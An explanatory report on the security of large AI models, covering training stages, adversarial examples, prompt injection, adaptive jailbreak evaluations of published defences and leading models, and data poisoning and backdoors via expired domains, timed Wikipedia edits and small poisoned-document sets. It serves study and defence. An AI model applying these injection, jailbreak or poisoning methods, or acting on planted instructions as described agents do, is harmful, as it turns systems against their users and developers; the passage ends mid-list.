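# The security of large trained models, and whether defences added after training are enough

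## How large models are trained and where security came in

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and an image generator is one that produces pictures from a written description. Each consists of a design and a set of weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour. Developers choose an objective, which is a numerical measure of how well the model does on examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights, usually billions of them, a little at a time to improve that measure. Developers trained the large models of recent years mostly for capability, with little thought for attackers, and added most of the protections later. Anyone securing such a model, or judging whether it is secure, needs to know what each stage of training does and when each protection was added.

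### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, on a huge collection of text or images. For a text model, developers cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. In symbols, the algorithm looks for weights θ that make

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

as small as possible, where xₜ is the token at position t and p_θ is the probability that the model gave it. The sum is small when the model expected the text that actually came next. Predicting web pages, program code and mathematics well takes a great deal of knowledge, which is why so simple an objective yields a capable model. The model also absorbs whatever else was in the collection.

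A pretrained model continues text. It does not dependably answer questions, nor does it tend to refuse them. Post-training covers the later, smaller stages that teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the classic sequence. The model first trains on ideal answers, still by predicting the next token. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, the main model generates its own answers, and the algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to increase the second model's score, called the reward. Many developers now also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model directly on the pairs, without the second model. The training on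 ideal answers is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen dataset, by its developer or anyone else with access.

Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two openly documented models. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, and SmolLM3 on 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. (Both also had a middle stage, of 150 billion and 3.2 trillion tokens respectively.) The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model whose later stages used about 2.9 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning, which trains the model using rewards. Token counts are a poor measure of a stage's influence, since post-training visibly changes how a model behaves,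 but they do show how much training comes before a model is taught to refuse requests.

Image generators are trained in much the same sequence, but with a different first objective. In pretraining, the developer adds random noise to a picture and trains the network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The loss, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the predicted and real noise. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes such a stage and then three more: fine-tuning on instruction-style examples, DPO on preferred and rejected pictures, and a reinforcement stage in which reward models score the network's own output. It lists harmlessness among the gains from DPO, along with closer adherence to the prompt and fewer visible artefacts. Developers also filter the training pictures. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven filtering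 stages, with the stated aims of quality, diversity and a good match between caption and picture. A filter for quality may well let through a sharp, well-captioned picture that an attacker planted.

No attacker appears in any of these objectives. Pretraining averages the error over text as people wrote it and pictures as people posted them, and post-training averages a reward over a sample of prompts. An attacker does not sample. He searches for the input on which the model does worst. If J(θ, x, y) is the error on input x with correct answer y, ordinary training looks for

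min over θ of the average of J(θ, x, y),

whereas resistance to an attacker who may add a change η to the input would call for

min over θ of the average of [max over permitted η of J(θ, x + η, y)].

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that standard training does not aim to make image classifiers, simpler networks that only label pictures, resistant to hostile inputs, so developers have to add that aim to the procedure. With a large model, a developer can include hostile prompts in the post-training examples. The model then learns to refuse those prompts and similar ones, but how similar they must be is a separate question.

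### The claim of 2023

In August 2023 some 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to break eight large language models supplied by Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each participant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, said that security had been "an afterthought" in the training of such models. It quoted Gary McGraw, a software security veteran and co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, warning against the temptation to sprinkle "magic security dust" on finished systems, to patch them until they behave, or to bolt security apparatus on the side. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, compared the state of the field to computer security thirty years earlier.

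Two years earlier, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had come to a similar view in its final report. *Defending America in the AI Era* found that, "with rare exceptions", protection had been an afterthought in the engineering and fielding of AI systems, and that research on it was underfunded. It cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The two findings are not independent, because the Associated Press report quotes the Commission. The Commission was also writing about AI systems of every sort, before the public had chatbots.

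The fact that security came late does not prove McGraw's engineering claim that protection added late will not be adequate. A lock fitted after a house is finished still works. Testing McGraw's claim requires looking at how well each kind of late protection holds up, which means first saying what the protection is supposed to achieve.

### Four properties, and the attacks on them

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service, making the model work incorrectly, extracting private information, or enabling uses the owner forbids. Dealing with disruption is largely a routine part of running an online service. If we set it aside, a secure model has four properties.

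- It behaves correctly on hostile inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which turn it against the person it works for.
- It does not leak its training data, even to a user who crafts prompts to draw out passages that the model has memorised.
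- It has no hidden behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. One way to create it is data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what the model learns, and which researchers have priced at as little as $60.
- Its safeguards survive attack and tampering. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak is one technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of requests. Tampering goes further and changes the weights, for instance by fine-tuning the refusals away. That is easiest with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

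Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, a model can refuse every dangerous request and still follow an instruction hidden in a document.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are easy to confuse because both arrive as text, and because Vassilev and colleagues also count hostile text from the user as prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. From here on, "prompt injection" means an attack in which someone else plants instructions in text the model reads, making the user the victim. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In an example from the Associated Press report, Tom Bonner of the security firm HiddenLayer got a Google system to label a piece of malware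 harmless by inserting a line that called it safe to use.

Judging whether a model has any of the four properties requires a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. The hardest attack to stop is usually an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. "Attack success rate" can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets that are eventually broken. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 300 attempts at each target will break about 95% of them.

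### Adversarial examples and the linear case

The study of such attacks is older than large language models. The subtitle of *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey, dates the field's rise to ten years earlier, and spammers were already misspelling words to get past filters. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) turned evasion into a general procedure. The attacker starts with a malicious file and changes it step by step in the direction that most quickly lowers the classifier's score for how malicious it looks, up to a fixed limit on the total change. The paper is an early example of a proper threat model because it specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In one version the attacker knows the whole classifier, and in another the attacker has to collect similar data, train a stand-in classifier and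 attack that. The detectors proved easy to evade on a realistic task, detecting malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

Late in the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, treats the two discoveries as concurrent, with Biggio's published first. For every network and every picture they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. In one set of photographs, the altered versions were all labelled as ostriches. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained separately on different data. Random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the handwritten digits still left about half of them correctly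 classified, while designed changes about a sixteenth as large left none.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that fits in a few lines. Take a classifier that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so that its score is Σ wᵢxᵢ. Now shift each input by a small amount e in the direction of its weight: up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative. Every term grows by e|wᵢ|, and the score rises by

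e × Σ|wᵢ| = e × (mean absolute weight) × (number of inputs).

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier has a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record is 1/255, which nobody will notice. Moving every input by that much in the direction that raises the score adds 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, that is enough to take the classifier from 5% confidence to 95%. If the inputs move by the same amount in random directions, their contributions mostly cancel. With every weight at 0.01 in size, the typical change is then about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller, so testing with noisy pictures will not reveal the problem.

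For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient, which gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the error fastest. They then took a single step, changing each pixel by an amount e in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. A step of about 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. With a much larger, visible step of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

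It is less clear how much of the vulnerability of deep networks comes from linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from an original picture to its altered version and found that it crossed many separate linear regions, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear in that neighbourhood. Theorists are still working on the question, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses it for the main family of image networks. The worked case does show that a model can be vulnerable without any unusual defect, since an ordinary sum over many inputs is enough.

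### Why a flaw in a model is not a bug

A programmer who finds a bug in conventional software can usually trace it to a line of code, correct the line and run the tests again. The weakness in the linear example can't be traced to a single weight, because each one contributes only about 0.00004 to the shift. No single weight is wrong, and the same weights produce the correct answers on ordinary pictures. Changing enough of them to remove the weakness may also change other behaviour, in places that nobody thought to test.

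The flaw also does not come from any single part of the training process. Szegedy and colleagues found weaknesses that separately trained networks shared. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that weaknesses can also differ between language models whose training was the same except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. A fix for one model may therefore not work on another trained the same way.

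Flaws in models are also statistical. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers asked participants to examine a version of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a second model guarding it, and to look for behaviour worse than its documentation stated. One documented claim was that it would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A single bad answer could not disprove that claim, and the top tier of prizes required hundreds of samples. The winner of the prize for best single submission, writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described asking for help with laws that do not exist and receiving confident summaries of them. The submission led to a warning in the documentation, which was a sensible response but did not remove the flaw as correcting a line of code might.

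### Where a developer can intervene

Without a line to correct, a developer has to choose a stage at which to act.

| Stage | What a developer can do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Select and clean the data; change the objective | Built in |
| Post-training | Teach refusals; use adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it, with the correct responses | After pretraining, before release |
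| Work on the trained weights | Test them and look inside; edit the model, changing selected weights directly to alter a particular fact or behaviour; apply unlearning, so that the model no longer has some knowledge or ability | After pretraining, usually before release |
| Deployment | Add safety classifiers; limit what the model can reach and do | After pretraining, before or after release |
| Maintenance | Watch for new attacks, patch, retrain, withdraw | After release |

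A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model or probe that checks requests, outputs or internal activity and can block an answer. Blocking a harmless request is a false positive, and the false-positive rate limits how strict a developer can make the classifier.

Everything below the first row is a post-hoc defence, meaning protection added after pretraining without repeating it, whether in the weights or around the model. McGraw distrusted security added to systems "after they are built", a phrase that covers two different periods for a large model. Between pretraining and release, the developer alone holds the weights and has months to test, retrain or start again. After release, the developer has to repair the model while people are attacking it. Both periods are late by McGraw's standard, but evidence that patches fail after release does not show that refusal training done before release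 fails. Developers can do little to repair an open-weight model once it is released. They can publish a better version, but people who have the old one can keep it and remove its protections.

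## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt

An attacker can usually study a defence before choosing an attack, either by reading the paper that describes it or by trying different inputs to see what it blocks. If a developer tests the defence only with attacks that predate it, the results show how well it works against attackers who don't know about it. Researchers learned this first with image classifiers and then with language models. In both cases, the published results looked excellent until someone seriously tried to break the defences.

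### Setting up the test

A test needs a property specific enough that a result could count against it, such as "The model gives no working instructions for a nerve agent to a user who can send it any text." "The model is safe" is too vague. Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village at DEF CON, raised this problem in the 2025 *Hackers' Almanack*, a report on the previous summer's convention. He argued that the public cannot properly red-team a model (attack it with its owner's agreement to find its weaknesses) while the documentation of what it should do is fragmented. The OLMo exercise at that convention was an attempt to do better by giving participants documented claims to test.

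The tester then sets the attacker's access and computing budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish between attackers who have the model's weights, those who see only its probabilities for each token, and those who see only the finished text. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention that cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They also allow the attacker a lot of computing power, because they don't consider a defence strong if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs.

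A test must also define what counts as a successful attack, and judging only the final answer can mislead. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey of jailbreaks against agents (models that plan and use tools), found that a filter can clean up the final answer while the planning, memory and tool use behind it remain unsafe. For example, an agent may give a harmless final answer after it has already sent a harmful email. Automated judges can also give misleading scores. One of Nasr and colleagues' attack programs had to make a model print a chosen phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but provided no evidence about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

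A filter that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the tester also has to run ordinary requests through the defended model, count the false positives and the tasks it no longer finishes, and measure the added delay. Mia and colleagues also want the defended model compared with the undefended one, because recent models already refuse many plainly harmful requests and a new defence should not get credit for those refusals.

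People and programs start attacking the defence only after this. Most attack programs repeatedly propose inputs, score the responses, and use the most promising inputs to propose better ones. People work in much the same way but try a wider range of ideas.

### How the image defences fell

By 2017, one popular protection against adversarial examples was to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector to flag altered pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten such detectors and got past all of them. An ordinary attack looks for a small change η to a picture x that makes the classifier mislabel x + η, and the detectors had done well against pictures made this way. Carlini and Wagner also required the detector's score on x + η to stay below the level that sets off the alarm.

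Other defences seemed to stop the search altogether. The attacks of the time followed the gradient of the error, and some defences left no usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the classifier. Pixels at 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect on the output, the computed gradient is zero, and the attack fails. But there are still misclassified images close to the original, because raising the pixel from 0.43 to 0.46 changes its rounded value to 0.5.

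In a 2018 paper, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect obfuscated gradients and warned that it gives "a false sense of security". They found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year relied on it, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. Their methods were simple. If a defence rounded the pixels, they computed the gradient as if the rounding were absent, and if it added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Neither method would have broken a defence that actually removed the nearby errors.

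After that, researchers who proposed defences knew they should try adaptive attacks, and many did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, although the designers had attempted adaptive evaluations themselves. The designers' attacks were often not well suited to the particular defence. Adapting an attack requires judging where a defence is weak, and a designer who hopes it will hold is not the best person to judge that.

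The standard of testing then dropped with language models. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defences in 2025 strictly worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. This is partly because words, unlike pixels, don't vary smoothly, which makes gradient attacks on text slow and unreliable. GCG, a well-known one, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of 20 tokens. Many researchers instead used fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or ran an off-the-shelf attack program without adapting it.

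### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, reported attacks on twelve published defences. They drew on four families of attack and chose for each defence whichever looked most likely to work:

- Gradient search, which they used on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model without safety training gets five rounds to improve each attempt, over 32 sessions, and the algorithm updates its weights according to its success.
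- Evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per target.
- People, in a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The published attack success rates for most of the defences had been near zero. Unless otherwise noted, each percentage in the table below is the share of test cases that the attack eventually broke. The rates for the four filters come from tests in which they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmarks differ between defences, so the table is not a ranking.

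| Defence | How it should work | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% by reinforcement learning, 96% by gradient |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
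| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | The same aim, in a model that uses tools | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a second model can still repeat a secret | Bypassed in every case; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
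| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76% without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |

The prompting defences failed against adaptive attacks, although fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Spotlighting and sandwiching both remind the model of the user's task. The successful attacks presented the malicious action as a step needed to complete that task, so the reminder did not help.

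Training against known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign had a published attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of injections. In many of the successful attacks on defences of this type, the attacker's text imitated instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where training on adversarial examples prepared in advance also failed. Generating new attacks against the current weights at every training step did make classifiers robust, but only to the kind of attack used in training.

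Many of the injections that got past the filters read like routine office administration, such as a policy note or a reminder to log something. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of real office administration. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but with it in place Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without any defence. Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. With PromptGuard, the model still completed 72% of its tasks, but the filter stopped almost no attacks.

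Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. The attack redefined the user's task instead of replacing it, and the second model still repeated the key. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. An attacker who knew this could write instructions that didn't apply when the model was summarising. Knowing about the second run raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%, so most of the weakness didn't depend on that knowledge.

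People did better than the programs. On 29 scenarios that both tried, the participants together broke all of them and the evolutionary search broke 69%. The comparison somewhat favours people, because hundreds of them were trying and the search had only one run at each scenario. Of the three participants who attempted the whole set, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The competition also shows that the two meanings of "attack success rate" can give very different figures. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model, yet participants still beat every challenge.

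GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, was harder to break than the other models in the study. The search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in about half with Spotlighting or PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger search budget would close the gap, but they did not test this. A fixed attack scored 0% on GPT-5 Mini with or without a defence, so a tester who used only that attack could have declared any of the defences a success. The study also left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Those defences limit the tasks an agent can do, but because they were left out, the study does not show that every defence can be broken.

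### From minutes to hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading models by arrangement with their developers, relying on skilled people's time where academic studies rely on queries. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was getting harder. It compared biological misuse attacks on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while jailbreaking the second took over seven hours and a new technique.

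The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, which is a lot to infer from two tests. AISI calls the progress uneven and reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. Progress also varies by subject, because developers concentrated their effort on biology. In a talk published as *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

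AISI found almost no relation between models' capability, measured by a science benchmark, and their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much work the developer put into the safeguards. This is encouraging for defences added after training, because the added layers seem to be why attacks took more hours, although a determined attacker could still put in that much time.

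### A leaderboard of jailbreaks

By the summer of 2026, the gap between developers had become easy to measure. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of the 1,500 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

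The requests covered five domains of harm (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber), with 72 requests in each. Each attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. An attack that passed both rounds was tested on all 72 and counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
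|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The expert mostly achieved higher success rates by exploiting weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains, both methods' success rates put the combinations in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.93). A low-effort random search is therefore a decent guide to where a model is weak, but a poor guide to how weak it is. Biology was again the best defended domain, and random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models. Grok 4.5 also resisted the expert's biology attacks, ten of which had been universal on Grok 4.3, but it did no better than Grok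 4.3 in the other domains.

Each average dollar figure is the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, and it assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain. Timm and colleagues' stricter estimate for the same domain is $206, for an attacker who needs a single jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and gains nothing from near-copies. The models rank in the same order under every variation they tried, but I would not advise a buyer to plan around any particular price.

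The lower bound of $14,200 depends on how far the search went before it stopped without success, and does not measure how strong the safeguards are. This is why it is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok and Gemini in biology.

### What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose each independent attempt on a model has a 0.5% chance of success. A tester who makes 100 attempts will find nothing about 61% of the time, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, and may well report that the defence held. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

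1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or 99.3%. Real attempts aren't independent. Near-copies of a failed attack tend to fail as well, which helps the defender, and an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula. A provider may also notice a thousand strange requests and close the account. But the tester and the attacker are running the same search, and the one who runs it longer sees more.

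If n random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore compatible with up to 0.3% of the whole collection being universal jailbreaks, or 300,000 out of 100 million combinations.

The scoring is less certain. When people checked 600 of the responses, the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that actually worked on 95% of requests would have scored about 73%, below the threshold. The search also covered only one kind of attack. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have taken too many resources. Attacks of this kind broke the twelve defences.

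The UK institute's testing has shown that such a search can miss universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 records that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular jailbreaks, so FAR.AI probably tested a later and stronger version, but the institute expected further work to find similar ones. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, but The Decoder reported that the institute did find one.

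More computing power doesn't allow testing to prove that a model is secure. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and surely found some that attackers would otherwise have found first. One universal jailbreak is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, but a search that finds none rules out only the attacks that testers tried, at the effort they put in. FAR.AI therefore presents its standard as a minimum, which a model can meet without being secure.

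### Whether worst-case attacks are the right test

Some researchers think this effort is misdirected. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that much of the work on imperceptible changes to images did not model a plausible attacker. Someone who wants to fool a camera seldom needs to keep the change invisible. For language models, the objection is that criminals copy jailbreaks from forums rather than train attacker models with reinforcement learning. On this view, researchers who focus on the worst possible input will neglect the ordinary misuse that causes most of the harm, and may reject filters that would have stopped much of it.

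Nasr and colleagues concede that the filters their attacks defeated can still block unsophisticated attackers. They assume an attacker with a nearly unlimited budget, which is much better suited to testing whether a defence is sound than to estimating how often it will fail in use. A shop's customer-service chatbot may need no more testing than a list of common jailbreaks and a count of false positives.

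The objection is weaker against the recent results than against the image research where it began. The attacks that beat the twelve defences were mostly ordinary prose, and people wrote many of them. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evolutionary search typically found a working injection within 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, which is few enough to run in an afternoon. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, anyone can copy it, so the finder's skill matters more than the average user's. For the gravest kinds of misuse, even one success may be too many, so it is realistic to test against the worst case.

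## Checking what the training data left in the model

Developers collect most pretraining data from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can plant material there before the model exists. Illegal pictures and private details also get into the data without any attacker. A developer can check where the data came from, whether it has changed since it was collected, and whether it contains known illegal or planted material. After training, the developer can also check how much of the data the model can reproduce.

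### Collections that nobody reads

Developers of text models typically start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and add other sources such as Wikipedia. Image collections often come from the same archive. LAION, a nonprofit that builds open datasets, searched it for pictures with text attached. It then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to discard poor matches. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the resulting collection of 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and captions.

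LAION published links to the pictures, not the pictures, so anyone who trains on the collection has to download them from the original websites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that many large image datasets work this way because of storage cost, privacy and copyright.

A person viewing one image a second without a break would need about 185 years to see all of LAION-5B. Developers check the data with programs instead. They accept some bad examples because large networks tolerate a lot of random error in their data, although they tolerate errors chosen by an attacker much less well.

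### Two ways into a dataset

Checking provenance means establishing where each item came from, when, and who could have changed it. A web address alone doesn't establish this, because its owner can change. If the owner stops paying for the domain and it expires, an attacker can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards then gets the new picture with the old caption.

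Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 408 million pictures, or the similar COYO-700M. That is about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. To test whether so few pictures could affect a model, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

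An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot program went through the English articles in a fixed order, starting on the 1st and 20th of each month, so an attacker could usually predict to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing anything, that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They did not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its blocks on abusive users, so a real attacker would probably manage much less. They also looked for past attacks through expired domains in two datasets and found none.

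Hashes can stop attackers from using expired domains to replace pictures in a dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the publisher lists a hash for every picture, the download program can discard any file that no longer matches. Six of the affected datasets adopted this check after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. However, it can also discard many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Looser fingerprints tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them.

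Holding each Wikipedia snapshot back for a day, and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time, would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. This doesn't work for a crawl of the whole web, which has no editors and no trusted original to compare it with.

### How much poison a model needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to attack, because they are trained on more data and the attacker would have to supply more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then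 random tokens.

At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. With 100 documents the attack failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which makes

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens.

The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or one token in about 620,000. For a model of 600 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The larger model saw over 20 times as much clean text and still learned the backdoor as well as the smaller one. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of its data would have had 260 million tokens, or about 600 times as many as the attack used.

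If 250 poisoned documents were still enough for the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, they would make up 0.000007% of the text. This is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues trained no model on that much data. An attacker would find it easy to supply that amount. Souly and colleagues estimate that the 6.5% of Wikipedia an attacker might alter makes up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

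The main limit of the result is that gibberish is a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They found it again in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model answer harmful requests and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They don't know whether a more complicated backdoor, such as an agent that misbehaves only in certain situations, would need more documents. They also put the poison directly into their own datasets, but a real attacker has to get it past the developer's filters. A quality filter would probably catch random tokens, but fluent text is harder to catch.

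### Whether the poison survives post-training

Souly and colleagues stopped before post-training, so their result doesn't show that a finished chatbot would still have the backdoor. When they kept training the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

An earlier experiment went further. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of a dataset of 100 billion tokens, pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on it, and then post-trained them on example answers and with DPO. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

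- producing gibberish after a trigger, which survived;
- repeating the private text in the prompt after a trigger, which survived;
- preferring a chosen product or false fact, which needed no trigger and survived;
- answering harmful requests after a trigger, which did not survive.

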